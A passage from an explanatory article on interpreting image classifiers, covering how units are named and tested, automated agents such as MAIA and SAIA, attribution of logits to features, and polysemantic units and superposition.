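2. Compress each list of activations to 50 numbers and then to two, so that the images form a map on which similar ones lie close together.
3. Divide the map into ten clusters.
4. For each cluster, average the 15 images nearest to its centre, pixel by pixel.
5. Start activation maximisation from this blurred average instead of from noise.

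For the "grocery store" class, this gave separate images of rows of produce, a scene with a cashier, and a shop front from the car park. A single image would have hidden how little these have in common. The network scored some of the images higher for another class, such as "fig" or "custard apple", than for "grocery store". Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune point out that the training photographs have the same ambiguity, because many labelled "grocery store" show little except fruit.

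The method also works for units inside the network. For these units, the researcher clusters the 1,000 images, out of 50,000, that activate each unit most. Units in later layers had more varied facets than units in early layers.

The researcher chooses the number of images, so it may not match the number of things the unit responds to. Ten clusters give ten images even if the unit responds to only one thing. Each search also starts from an average of real photographs, so some of the result may be left over from that starting image. The clusters can only contain types of input that are in the collection. *Feature Visualization* says the approach has had limited success, but that methods based on a dataset can split a feature more naturally than the diversity term does.

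### Testing a name

Looking at more images helps a researcher propose a better name for the feature, but it does not test the name. To test it, the researcher uses the name to predict which new inputs should activate the unit and which should not, then measures the activations.

If unit 143 detects fur texture, it should respond strongly to a close-up of a bear's coat and weakly to a hairless dog. If it detects the top of a dog's head, it should do the opposite. These two images are therefore much better for choosing between the descriptions than another photograph of a spaniel, which should activate the unit under either one.

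The test needs both kinds of prediction because a name can fail in two ways. A name is too broad if it fits many inputs that do not activate the unit, and too narrow if it leaves out inputs that do. Suppose a unit is active for 10 images out of 1,000, and a researcher considers three names:

| Name | Images that fit the name | Active images that fit the name | Fitting images that are active | Correlation |
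|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal | 200 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 200 | 0.20 |
| Dog fur | 12 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 12 | 0.91 |
| Poodle fur | 2 | 2 of 10 | 2 of 2 | 0.45 |

A researcher who looks only at the ten active images cannot tell whether "animal" or "dog fur" is the better name, because both fit all ten. According to *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025), most human evaluations of names have this flaw. Participants see the most strongly activating images and rate how well the name fits, which measures only recall, the share of active images that the name covers.

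Oikarinen and colleagues recommend using correlation to judge a unit's name. They correlate the unit's activation with the presence of the named concept across all images in a collection. The correlation falls if the name is too broad or too narrow, and it also takes moderate activations into account.

Measuring how well a name fits a unit is expensive, because people have to check every image for the concept. With three raters per image, the team estimated a cost of about $600 for one name of one unit. Raters also gave the wrong answer about 13% of the time, which matters a great deal for rare concepts. If 10 of 1,000 images show dog fur, raters would falsely report fur in about 129 of the others. By choosing the most informative images and combining ratings statistically, the team reduced the cost of its full comparison from an estimated $108,000 to $720.

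The best names in this comparison were weighted sums of concepts, such as "3 × dog + 2 × cat", which outperformed names written by recent systems based on large language models. A short phrase may be the wrong way to describe a unit that responds to several things to different degrees.

### MAIA

A network has thousands of units, so researchers have tried to automate the whole procedure. *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) describes MAIA, a system built around GPT-4V, a language model that can also process images. MAIA writes short programs that run experiments on a unit, and uses the results to revise a list of hypotheses until it settles on a name.

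MAIA usually begins with the 15 photographs that activate the unit most. It can then generate new images from text prompts, or edit an image to change one thing, such as replacing a bow tie with a plain shirt or adding antelope horns to a horse. Its synthetic images come from a text-to-image model, not from activation maximisation, and it uses them to test a name it has already proposed for the unit. A researcher could test a name taken from a maximising input in the same way.

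Rott Shaham and colleagues evaluated the names of 100 units from each of three networks. For comparison, eight interpretability researchers used the same tools to name a quarter of the units. For every name, a language model wrote seven prompts for images that should activate the unit and seven for unrelated images. The team pooled the prompts for the names from MAIA, the researchers and an earlier system called MILAN, which describes a unit's dataset examples in one pass without running experiments. Another language model then used each name to pick the seven prompts most likely to activate the unit and the seven least likely. Pooling helps expose names that are too narrow. If a unit responds to trains and dogs but its name is "trains", the model may pick a dog prompt as unlikely to activate it, and the resulting image will activate it strongly.

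CLIP-Dissect is a simpler method that uses CLIP to choose a name for the unit from a fixed list.

| Network | MILAN | CLIP-Dissect | MAIA | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 2.99 | 3.37 | 3.50 | 4.15 |
| CLIP image encoder | 2.79 | 3.36 | 3.41 | 3.29 |
| DINO (a vision transformer) | 1.03 | 0.44 | 1.93 | 1.97 |

MAIA beat MILAN on all three networks and came close to the experts on two. Compared with CLIP-Dissect, which picks a name from a list, MAIA's experiments brought a large improvement only on DINO. On ResNet-152 and CLIP, the gap in activation between images that should and should not activate the unit was slightly larger with CLIP-Dissect, because the unrelated images produced lower activations.

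Real units have no known correct name, so the team also built 85 artificial units from an object detector, whose names were known, such as "stripes" or "trains or instruments". Human judges thought MAIA's description was closer to the true name than MILAN's in 73% of comparisons, and closer than the experts' in 53%.

In another test, people read a description of a ResNet-152 unit and chose which of four sets of photographs activated it strongly. They were right 78.5% of the time with MAIA's descriptions, 66% with MILAN's and 85% with the experts', compared with 25% expected from guessing.

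Researchers were still using MAIA in October 2026. *AnyBottle* (2026) lets a version of MAIA run up to 25 rounds of experiments to name each visual concept.

### A successor that checks its own conclusions

MAIA stops once it has reached a conclusion. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) describes SAIA, a system partly from the same group that adds a further test. SAIA studies the output of a whole classifier and looks for attributes that raise the score for an object, such as a classroom in the background for "teacher".

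When SAIA reaches a conclusion, a separate language model writes ten prompts for images that should score high and ten for images that should score low. All twenty contain the object, but only the first ten contain the attribute. If the classifier's scores for the two groups are too close, SAIA receives the images and scores and starts again. In one case, it had concluded that a classifier preferred teddy bears in "educational settings". Images of a child interacting with the bear scored highest, so SAIA narrowed its description to "child interaction". Most runs finish within two to four rounds.

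Li and colleagues tested SAIA on 130 artificial classifiers, each with a known dependence on one attribute. SAIA's descriptions predicted the classifiers' scores better with each round of testing, and better than descriptions from a version of MAIA with the same language model and tools. SAIA's advantage was modest when a language model judged which description was closer to the truth. For classifiers with a strong dependence, the language model chose SAIA's description over each of three alternatives about 60% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference.

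Classifiers that combined two attributes were harder to describe. On five that required both attributes, such as a wooden bench on a beach, SAIA found both in four cases and the MAIA version in none. On five others that required only one of the two, SAIA found both in one case and the MAIA version in none. For a classifier that preferred benches that were wooden or on a beach, SAIA's description was traditional park benches with backrests in natural settings. Five classifiers are a small sample, but the result suggests that automated naming is weakest for units with several unrelated triggers, because the search tends to stop once it finds one explanation that works.

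The team also checked some of SAIA's findings on real photographs. YOLOv8, an object detector, gave pedestrians an average score of 0.49 with a crosswalk and 0.07 without one, a larger difference than on generated images. For CLIP and "teacher", the difference shrank from 0.05 on generated images to 0.02 on photographs. Generated images can therefore show the right direction of an effect but misstate its size.

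### What a high score can hide

In *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026) use a simpler test that needs no agent. Their method, SIEVE, groups the image patches that activate a unit and uses CLIP to propose names for each group. It then generates images from each name and counts how many activate the unit more strongly than 99% of ordinary photographs. For one unit in a ResNet-18, CLIP proposed both "small round beards" and "curly dense coat". 98% of the coat images passed the threshold, compared with 26% of the beard images.

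For a ResNet-50, an average of 86% of the images generated from SIEVE's names passed, against 58% for CLIP-Dissect. Part of this difference arises because SIEVE discards names with below-average scores and reports the average for the rest. Without the verification step, SIEVE's figure was 73%.

The test can also give a perfect score to a name that is too narrow, although it catches names that are wrong or too broad. If the unit responds to every kind of fur, images of curly dense coats will all activate it, and the result won't show that straight fur would too. Checking a name only against the top dataset examples can let through one that is too broad, so the two tests work better together.

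### Confirmation bias

A person or model that already favours one description of a feature tends to run tests that the description will pass. Rott Shaham and colleagues describe a case in which MAIA generated one underwater image that activated a unit more strongly than any of the dataset examples, gave the unit an overly specific description based on that image, and ran no further tests. This may be partly because MAIA was instructed to update its hypotheses only when an image produced a higher activation than earlier experiments had. This rule favours the most extreme image over the most informative one.

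As a partial remedy, MAIA can pass its images to a fresh copy of the language model, which describes them without having seen the hypotheses. The same precaution would work for people, who could ask someone who has not heard the proposed name to describe the maximising inputs. The team still considers human supervision necessary to catch this kind of mistake.

The tools can introduce their own bias. One text-to-image model that Li and colleagues used almost always drew a man when prompted for a person wearing a tie. If a classifier responds more strongly to ties on men, these images all score high, and there are too few images of women wearing ties to reveal the preference. When the team deliberately varied this bias, SAIA still found the preference, but it needed more rounds when the generator favoured men. It also did worse on classifiers with unusual preferences, such as for aprons worn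 by men, probably because the language model's learned associations limited its hypotheses.

The choice of negative examples matters for the same reason. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) describes a less resource-intensive procedure in which a language model writes one sentence about up to five strongly activating samples, then uses it to sort new activating samples from random ones. Random samples can expose a name that fits almost everything, but few of them will be near misses. For unit 143, a random photograph of a street or a kitchen would be easy to reject whether the name was "dog", "dog's head" or "fur texture". A hairless dog and a fur coat would separate these names, but someone has to think to include those images.

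## Describing a decision as a combination of features

A single photograph activates hundreds of units, many of which have little effect on the label. Explaining the label "dog" by fur, a snout and grass therefore implies that each of these features raised the score for "dog", not just that the network detected them. To check this, a researcher has to work out how much of the score came from each feature.

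### Where the sum is exact

In the last layer of most classifiers, dividing the score takes only multiplication, because the logit of a class k is a weighted sum:

zₖ = w₁ₖa₁ + w₂ₖa₂ + … + wₙₖaₙ + bₖ

Here aᵢ is the activation of unit i, wᵢₖ is the learned weight from that unit to the class, and bₖ is a learned constant. The product wᵢₖaᵢ is the unit's contribution, and the logit is the sum of all the contributions and the constant. Setting one activation to zero while leaving the others unchanged lowers the logit by that unit's contribution, whatever the other activations are. InceptionV1 has 1,024 contributions for every class.

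Suppose a network has only three units in this layer and the constants are zero. A photograph activates the fur unit at 4, the snout unit at 2 and the grass unit at 3:

| Feature | Activation | Weight for "dog" | Contribution to "dog" | Weight for "cat" | Contribution to "cat" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fur | 4 | 0.9 | 3.6 | 0.8 | 3.2 | 0.4 |
| Snout | 2 | 0.7 | 1.4 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
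| Grass | 3 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Total | | | 5.6 | | 3.7 | 1.9 |

Fur contributes most to the "dog" logit, but it contributes almost as much to "cat". The "dog" logit exceeds the "cat" logit by 1.9, and the snout accounts for 1.2 of that. This difference decides the label, because under softmax the ratio of two probabilities depends only on the difference between their logits. With only these two classes, a difference of 1.9 gives "dog" a probability of 87%. Removing the fur would lower the "dog" logit from 5.6 to 2.0, but it would also lower the "cat" logit to 0.5, so "dog" would still have 82%. Removing the snout instead would lower it to 67%. The snout is therefore the main reason the network chose "dog" over "cat", even though fur contributes more to the "dog" logit.

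Visser, Roberts and Hammer (2026), in *Contrastive Concept Importance*, found the same pattern in a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet. They described its late activations for each class as combinations of ten directions, then divided the difference between two logits among those directions. For "beagle" against "English foxhound", which the network often confuses, several important directions raised both logits, so much of their effect on the difference cancelled. One direction from the beagle set favoured "foxhound". An ordinary importance ranking for "beagle" is unsigned, so a reader could easily have mistaken this direction for evidence of a beagle. The network confuses beagles with Rhodesian ridgebacks less often, and for that pair more directions raised the "beagle" logit while barely affecting the "ridgeback" logit.

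Visser and colleagues also removed the two highest-ranked directions for each of 202 pairs of classes. This changed the difference between the logits more than removing two random directions did. It also had more effect than removing the top two from an ordinary ranking, especially for directions that favoured the other class. They trust the order and signs of their scores more than the sizes, because ten directions reproduce the activations only approximately.

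A feature's contribution also depends on the baseline for its activation. The table uses zero. Suppose the baseline is instead an average photograph, with activations of 3 for fur, 0.5 for snout and 3 for grass. Relative to that baseline, fur adds 0.9 × (4 − 3) = 0.9 to the "dog" logit, snout adds 0.7 × (2 − 0.5) = 1.05, and grass adds nothing. The snout is now the main reason for the high "dog" score too.

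Comparing each feature with its average also lets a missing feature count as a reason. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) applies this comparison to a model that predicts named concepts from a photograph of a bird, then computes the species from those concepts. Several of the largest contributions to one "rose-breasted grosbeak" prediction came from absent concepts.

### Why earlier layers allow only an approximation

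Units near the output often detect things close to the labels, so saying that a network chose "dog" because it detected a dog's head explains little. Units in earlier layers detect fur, eyes and ears, but several non-linear steps separate those layers from the logit, and the effect of one feature can depend on which others are present.

*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* estimates a unit's contribution by multiplying its activation by the gradient of the logit:

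contribution of unit i ≈ aᵢ · ∂zₖ/∂aᵢ

In the last layer the gradient is simply the weight, so this is exact. In an earlier layer it describes only the effect of small changes. Suppose a later unit computes max(0, fur + snout − 5). With fur at 4 and the snout at 2, its output is 1. There are several reasonable ways to divide that 1 between the two features:

| Method | Fur | Snout | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
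| Activation times gradient | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Fall in output when one feature is removed | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Integrated gradients, starting from zero | 0.67 | 0.33 | 1 |

Integrated gradients, a common attribution method, raises all the activations together from a starting point and adds up the gradients along the way. The total is correct, but how it is divided among the features depends on the path. If fur rises to 4 first, the output stays at zero until the snout rises, so the whole output is attributed to the snout, and the reverse happens if the snout rises first. No division into separate shares can show that the unit responds to the combination.

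*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* acknowledges this problem but gives two reasons to keep using attribution. The step between adjacent layers is nearly linear, so attribution is well founded there. The article also reports, from experience, that attribution from high-level features to the output is much more consistent than attribution from pixels, though it gives no measurements to support this.

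Another option is to build a network in which the sum is exact at every layer. *FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) uses networks whose layers have no constants and multiply their input by weights that depend on that input. For any one image, all the layers above a chosen point are equivalent to a single weighted sum. *FaCT* also inserts sparse autoencoders, so that the network computes its logits from their features alone. This reduced accuracy on ImageNet by less than 3%. Deleting features in order of contribution lowered the logit and the accuracy faster than deleting them in the order given by approximate rankings.

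In one example, the network labelled a basketball photograph "volleyball". Features for a ball, jerseys and limbs contributed to both the basketball and volleyball logits, and each logit also had a feature of its own. A heatmap would have shown where the evidence was, but not that most of it fitted either sport.

The sum is exact only for the unaltered image. Removing a feature changes the weights on the others, so its contribution is not an exact measure of how far the logit would fall. The method also requires this special type of network, so it cannot explain an ordinary classifier already in use.

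### Grouping units into a readable explanation

Even a perfect attribution is hard to read if it consists of 100,000 numbers. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* deals with this by combining attribution with synthetic inputs that maximise a feature and a method for grouping units.

"The Building Blocks of Interpretability" begins with a semantic dictionary. For one position in a photograph, the dictionary sorts the units by activation and shows each unit's maximising input next to its number. The reader sees pictures of a floppy ear, a snout and fur, not just unit numbers. The article uses pictures rather than names because names lose detail. For example, InceptionV1 has several floppy-ear detectors, which seem to differ in how long and droopy the ears are and in what surrounds them.

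Attribution can then be summed in two ways. Summing over all channels at one position shows which part of the photograph mattered, but mixes everything the network detected there. Summing each channel over all positions instead shows which detector mattered, but loses the location. Keeping every neuron separate preserves both kinds of information, but produces far too many numbers.

The article therefore groups neurons with non-negative matrix factorisation. The computer writes the layer's activations as a table with a row for each position and a column for each channel. It then looks for a few groups, each with a list of strengths over the positions and a list of strengths over the channels, whose products add up to approximately the original table. Here is a small example:

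| | Fur | Snout | Grass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Position 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Position 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

Two groups reproduce this table exactly. One is "furry face", made of 2 parts fur and 1 part snout, with strength 2 at position 1 and 1 at position 2. The other is "grass", which has a channel strength of 3 and occurs only at position 3. Describing the InceptionV1 layer's 100,352 activations with six groups takes only 4,248 numbers. None of the numbers can be negative, so groups can only add to one another. The authors found that this made the groups seem more independent and meaningful, although it takes more groups to describe the activations equally well.

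A group's attribution is the sum of its members' attributions. For example, fur might have a total activation of 6 and a "dog" logit gradient of 0.9 at every position, the snout 3 and 0.7, and grass 3 and 0.2. The furry face then contributes 6 × 0.9 + 3 × 0.7 = 7.5 to the logit, and the grass contributes 3 × 0.2 = 0.6. The researcher can make a maximising input for each group and show it with a map of where the group is active and the group's contribution to each class.

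These groups describe one photograph, so the computer has to find new ones for each photograph. They also depend on whether it factorises a table of activations, gradients or attributions. Activations show what the network detected, gradients show what would change the output, and attributions show what produced the present output. A group that describes the activations well may combine two units with opposite effects on the logit, and the reader may not notice that these effects cancel. The article calls its interfaces speculative and does not test whether they help people understand a decision.

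### Directions that recur across a class

To learn what a network generally uses to recognise a class, we need directions that recur across photographs. CRAFT, a concept-based method, finds them by factorising the activations of many image crops from the class together. Each direction is a candidate concept. To explain a new photograph, CRAFT keeps the directions fixed and looks for the non-negative amounts of each that best reproduce the photograph's activations.

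Fel and colleagues combined CRAFT with MACO, their method for making natural-looking images. They decomposed a ResNet50 for all 1,000 ImageNet classes and published the most important concepts on a website called Lens. For each concept, the site shows an image that MACO produced to match the concept's direction, next to real image patches that strongly activate that direction. The researchers expect this to reduce confirmation bias, but their experiment with people tested images of whole classes, not these concept images.

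CRAFT's usual measure of importance is also hard to interpret. It estimates how much the output varies when the amount of a concept varies, so it is never negative, and a concept that lowers the logit can rank as highly as one that raises it. Visser and colleagues therefore used integrated gradients when they adapted CRAFT to compare two classes. Having separate directions for each class is another difficulty, because the "wheel" direction for one vehicle may differ from the "wheel" direction for another.

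### Putting the features into words

*Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features*, from December 2025, goes from one photograph to a short list of phrases. Its method, TEXTER, works as follows:

1. Integrated gradients identify the six neurons that contributed most to the predicted class.
2. MACO makes one image that maximises the sum of their activations.
3. A fitted linear map translates the network's features for this image into the feature space of CLIP.
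4. CLIP compares the result with 130 candidate phrases, of which a language model wrote 100 from the name of the class and a vision-language model wrote 30 after seeing the photograph.
5. The three closest phrases become the explanation.

For a photograph of a cat among cushions, TEXTER gave the explanation "whisker spots", while an earlier method that translates the features of the whole photograph gave "cushions". For a photograph of a water snake that the network labelled "stick insect", TEXTER's phrases included "slender antennae", which suggests that the network mistook twigs in the background for an insect's limbs.

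The main experiment checked whether the synthetic images preserved the original prediction. The team made them for 1,000 photographs, with and without a sparse autoencoder, and measured how often the network gave the image the same label as the photograph:

| Network | Without autoencoder | With autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 92% | 83% |
| DINO ResNet-50 | 79% | 48% |
| ViT (a vision transformer) | 11% | 99% |
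| DINO ViT-S/8 | 8% | 89% |

For the transformers, six autoencoder features were enough to recover the label, while six individual neurons described the evidence poorly. For the convolutional networks, using the autoencoder gave worse results. Even a score of 99% does not establish that the explanation fits the photograph, because maximising neurons that strongly support a class will tend to produce an image of that class even if other features also mattered in the photograph.

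The evidence for the phrases is weaker. On ResNet-50, their average CLIP similarity score was 0.227, compared with 0.207 for the earlier method and 0.205 for phrases drawn at random from the same list. These scores measure how well the phrases match TEXTER's own synthetic images, which favours TEXTER. The candidate list may also omit an unexpected reason for a decision, because most of its phrases describe features that a language model associates with the class.

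### Exaggerating a feature inside a photograph

A maximising input made from noise can look nothing like the photograph under discussion. *Feature Accentuation* (2024) starts the search from the photograph instead, and exaggerates whatever in it activates the feature:

x* = arg max E_τ [ f(τ(x)) − λ ‖h(τ(x)) − h(τ(x₀))‖ ]

Here x₀ is the photograph, f is the activation of the feature, and h is the list of activations in an early layer. The same random transformation τ applies to both images. The penalty keeps the new image's early-layer activations close to the photograph's, and λ controls how close. A very large λ prevents any visible change. If λ is very small, the result is an ordinary feature visualisation that no longer resembles the photograph.

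The result depends on the layer where the penalty is applied. A penalty on pixel differences allows faint patterns all over the background, because small changes to each pixel add little to the penalty even when they form edges that the network detects. A penalty in a late layer allows new objects to appear. Early layers gave the clearest results, with most of the change in the parts of the photograph that already activated the feature.

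The most useful examples are images that InceptionV1 misclassified. It labelled a photograph of a barber shop "truck", and when the researchers accentuated "truck" in the photograph, the wrinkled curtain turned into the side of a truck. In an archery scene labelled "chainsaw", the orange-tipped arrows became the handle and their grey shafts became the blade.

The method can also add evidence that was not in the original image. Accentuating "school bus" in a photograph of an iguana added bus-like features, although "school bus" was among the classes whose logits the iguana lowered most. A photograph that already activates the feature as strongly as possible hardly changes. The amount of change therefore does not measure how much of the feature was present. The researchers suggest hiding the changes wherever attribution is low, and judging attribution on a scale shared by many photographs so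 that an image with no trace of the feature stays unchanged.

They also tested whether accentuation helped people predict the activations of 50 units in InceptionV1. Participants saw a photograph patch that activated a unit, deliberately chosen to be unlike the unit's top dataset example, and then picked which of two similar patches would also activate it. With 97 or 98 people in each group, participants were right 50.3% of the time with no explanation, 55.9% with the top dataset example and 58.4% with the accentuated patch. The paper reports a statistically significant advantage for accentuation, but the advantage is small for a task where guessing gives 50%. For 17 of the 50 units, people did best with no explanation.

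### Changing a feature to test its effect

A researcher can test an attribution by changing the feature inside the network and measuring how the output changes. *SALVE*, also from December 2025, does this with features from a sparse autoencoder. Most of its experiments use a ResNet-18 fine-tuned on Imagenette, a set of ten ImageNet classes.

The autoencoder learns its features from the last layer before the logits, where the weighted sum is exact. To suppress a feature, the method shrinks the weights of the units that carry it:

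w′ᵢⱼ = wᵢⱼ · max(0, 1 − α|cⱼ|)

In this formula, wᵢⱼ is the weight from unit j to class i, cⱼ is how strongly the feature involves unit j, and α is the strength of the edit. Changing the minus sign to a plus enhances the feature. The edit is permanent, so the researcher can test the edited network on any number of photographs.

Suppressing the main "church" feature reduced accuracy on churches to nearly zero and left accuracy on the other nine classes almost unchanged. In a photograph of both a church and a golf ball, either suppressing the "church" feature or enhancing the "golf ball" feature changed the label from "church" to "golf ball". The suppression results were similar for a vision transformer.

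These results confirm that the feature matters for the label, but they give little evidence of what it detects. The method picked it because it was the feature most strongly and consistently active for churches, so it may do little more than detect the class. *SALVE* also reports that ROME, an editing technique that uses one example photograph and no features, reduces church accuracy just as effectively.

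In one experiment, both churches and old, column-shaped petrol pumps activated a "tower" feature. Suppressing the feature lowered accuracy on petrol pumps but hardly affected churches, probably because the network can also recognise churches by other features, such as stained glass. Suppressing it also slightly raised accuracy on chainsaws, while enhancing it lowered accuracy on them. The tower feature was evidently counting against "chain saw", which would be hard to guess from the synthetic images that maximise it.

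*SALVE* also measures how strongly a class depends on its main feature, by finding the α at which editing that feature brings the class's logit to zero, ignoring the constant. The predicted label changes as soon as another class's logit is larger, which on the vision transformer typically happened well before the original class's logit reached zero.

Shrinking the weights for one feature leaves the other features unchanged, and the resulting combination of features may never occur in a real photograph. Editing the photograph avoids some of this problem but usually changes several features at once. If someone replaces the grass behind a dog with sand, the grass unit stops responding, but units for green, fine texture and outdoor scenes may change too. An internal edit is therefore better than an edited photograph for testing the role of one feature, though the photograph is better for predicting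 what the network would do in a different setting.

### What the description leaves out

An explanation such as "fur, a snout and grass" normally lists only the largest positive contributions and omits inhibition, the features that lowered the score. In *CE-FAM* (2025), the concept "yellow", a trait of the goldfinch, made a large negative contribution to the bird class "indigo bunting". A list of positive contributions would not show that some yellow in the photograph could stop the network from labelling the bird an indigo bunting. *CE-FAM* could only check such contributions by eye, because they have no ground truth.

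Weak features can matter a great deal together. Suppose three named features contribute 5.6 to a logit in InceptionV1, and each of the other 1,021 channels contributes 0.005. Those other channels contribute 5.1 in total, though each is too weak to appear in any list. According to *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, a person would need hours to go through these weak features for one image.

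A list of contributions also omits interactions between features, as in the unit that responded only to fur and a snout together. It doesn't show how features are arranged, either. A snout below two eyes may affect the layers in between very differently from a snout in a corner of the photograph, but the list shows both as "snout".

The named features may not add up to the whole score. Factorisation and autoencoders reproduce the activations only approximately, and the logit also depends on what they miss. Some recent methods report this remainder. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) divides the logit of each word or word fragment that a model produces into contributions from known concepts, contributions from unnamed concepts, and a residual that neither explains. For image classifiers, *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025)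 adds a correction term and a residual to the contributions of its concepts.

The remainder is best compared with the difference between the top two logits. In the dog example, this difference was 1.9. If other, unnamed units together added 2 more to "cat" than to "dog", the label would be "cat", even though every number in the table was correct.

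## Whether the features match human concepts

An explanation such as "fur, a snout and grass" is useful only if the units behind it respond to what those words mean. A unit may instead be polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several things people regard as unrelated. Researchers can try to divide such a unit into parts that each have a name. A unit may also respond to a single property that helps the network but for which people have no concept, like the boundary between sharp and blurred detail that at first puzzled Olah and colleagues. Dividing the unit does not help in this case, so people have to learn a new concept or leave a gap in the explanation.

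### Scoring the overlap between a unit and a concept

In 2017, Bau, Zhou and colleagues proposed a way to measure the match in *Network Dissection*. They assembled more than 60,000 images with labels for more than 1,000 concepts, including colours, textures, materials, parts, objects and scenes. For objects and parts, the labels mark the exact pixels. The procedure for one unit is:

1. Run every image through the network and record the unit's activation at each position.
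2. Find the threshold that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of positions.
3. Enlarge each grid of activations to the size of the image and mark the pixels above the threshold. Call this set M.
4. Compare M with L, the pixels that carry the label for a concept.

The score is the intersection of the two sets divided by their union, with both counts summed over all images:

IoU = |M ∩ L| / |M ∪ L|

Suppose a unit is active on 1,000 pixels, people have labelled 3,000 pixels "dog", and 800 pixels are in both sets. The union has 3,200 pixels, so the score is 800/3,200, or 0.25. Bau and colleagues named each unit after its best-scoring concept if the score was above 0.04. By this measure, units in early layers mostly matched colours and textures, while later layers had more units for objects and parts.

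The threshold of 0.04 is lenient, and the score does not show whether a unit also responds to a second concept. If half of a unit's 1,000 active pixels fall on cats and half on cars, and there are 3,000 "cat" pixels, its score for "cat" is 500 / 3,500, or 0.14, so it passes easily and is labelled "cat". The score also cannot identify a concept missing from the list.

Bau and colleagues used the same score to test whether any direction in a layer matches concepts as well as a single unit does. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues had suggested this in 2013 in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, where the photographs that most activated random directions seemed to have as much in common as those that most activated single units.

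*Network Dissection* rotated a layer's axes to test whether its units match human concepts better than other directions do. Suppose one unit gives 4 for fur and 0 for wheels, and another gives 0 for fur and 4 for wheels. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees replaces these units with the directions (fur + wheel)/√2 and (wheel − fur)/√2. The first direction gives 2.83 for both a furry animal and a car. The next layer can reverse the rotation and compute the same label, so no information is lost. If concepts were spread evenly over all directions, the rotated axes would match as many of them as the original units did.

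When Bau and colleagues rotated a layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier, its axes matched far fewer distinct concepts than the original units had, and the number fell as the rotation increased. Training had evidently aligned many features with single units, although the network's accuracy did not require it. This is good evidence for studying units first, but it does not show that every unit has one meaning or that no other direction would match a concept better.

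### Directions that classify well but detect something else

Researchers can also start from a concept and look for a direction that detects it. For example, they collect photographs with and without stripes and train a linear classifier, called a probe, to separate the two groups by their activations in one layer. The probe's weights form the direction. Even if the probe classifies new photographs correctly, the direction may not stand for stripes.

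*Probing the Probes*, the 2025 paper that also made maximising inputs for directions, found this inference unreliable. The researchers deliberately built misaligned probes, which relied on things that tend to accompany a concept instead of the concept itself. These probes were about as accurate as ordinary ones. For example, a direction that responds to water would separate most photographs of fish from most of those without fish.

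The paper recommends also measuring accuracy on hard cases, overlap with the part of the image that contains the concept, and stability when the image is altered. Probes that took account of where the concept appears, and gave the same answer when it moved, did better on these measurements. Maximising inputs can also help. If the images for a "fish" direction show only ripples, there is reason to doubt that the direction represents fish.

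### Cats, foxes and cars

The best-known polysemantic unit is number 55 in mixed4e, a late layer of InceptionV1. In 2017, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert made a diverse set of maximising inputs for it, which showed cats, foxes and cars. *Zoom In* later described its triggers as cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues concluded that these had nothing in common, because the whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts in the maximising inputs looked to them like separate things.

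A unit that responds to both cat faces and car fronts can make an explanation misleading or ambiguous. If the unit is labelled "cat face", a list of contributions for a photograph of a taxi will include "cat face" as evidence for "cab". If it is labelled "cat face or car front", the list is accurate but doesn't show which of the two the network detected in the photograph.

The usual explanation for such units is superposition, which means that a layer represents more features than it has units by giving each feature a combination of units. Suppose a layer has four units and has to represent six kinds of object:

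| Object | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Car | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Tent | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Boat | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Clock | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Church | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Unit 1 responds to cats, cars and tents, which seems to make no sense. A unit in the next layer can still detect cats by computing max(0, unit 1 + unit 2 − 1), which gives 1 for a cat and 0 for each of the other objects. This fails when a car and a clock appear together, because all four units are then active and the next layer wrongly detects a cat. Superposition therefore works best for things that rarely appear in the same photograph. If superposition is common, the right thing to name is the combination of units rather than the single unit.

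In one circuit described in *Zoom In*, the strongest connections from the car unit, which was built from window and wheel detectors, led to several units in the next layer that seemed to be mainly dog detectors. Olah and colleagues suggested that the network was storing "car" in these units because photographs rarely contain both a car and a dog, so later layers could still separate the two.

A polysemantic unit does not prove superposition, though. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes three other ways a unit can become polysemantic. One is the rotated layer above, in which two features share two units and neither unit has a single meaning, although there are enough units for each feature to have its own. Another is a non-linear representation, such as a unit that could in principle take a value near 1 for one thing and near 3 for another.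 A network may also build representations by composition, without having separate features to find. Each case would call for a different remedy, but a maximising input looks much the same in all of them.

### Splitting a unit by what feeds it

If a unit has two triggers, each probably activates it through different units in the layer below. Suppose the inputs to a cat-and-car unit are detectors for eyes, whiskers, wheels and windows, all with a weight of 1. A cat activates these detectors at 3, 2, 0 and 0, and a car activates them at 0, 0, 2 and 3. The unit's activation is 5 both times, but no detector contributes in both cases.

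Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues used this idea in *PURE* (2024). They took the images that most strongly activate a unit, computed how much each lower unit contributed in each image, and grouped the images by these contributions. Each group defines a "virtual" unit with its own circuit, meaning the set of lower units and connections that activate it. On ResNets trained on ImageNet, the images within each group were more alike, as measured by CLIP, than when the team grouped them by activations alone.

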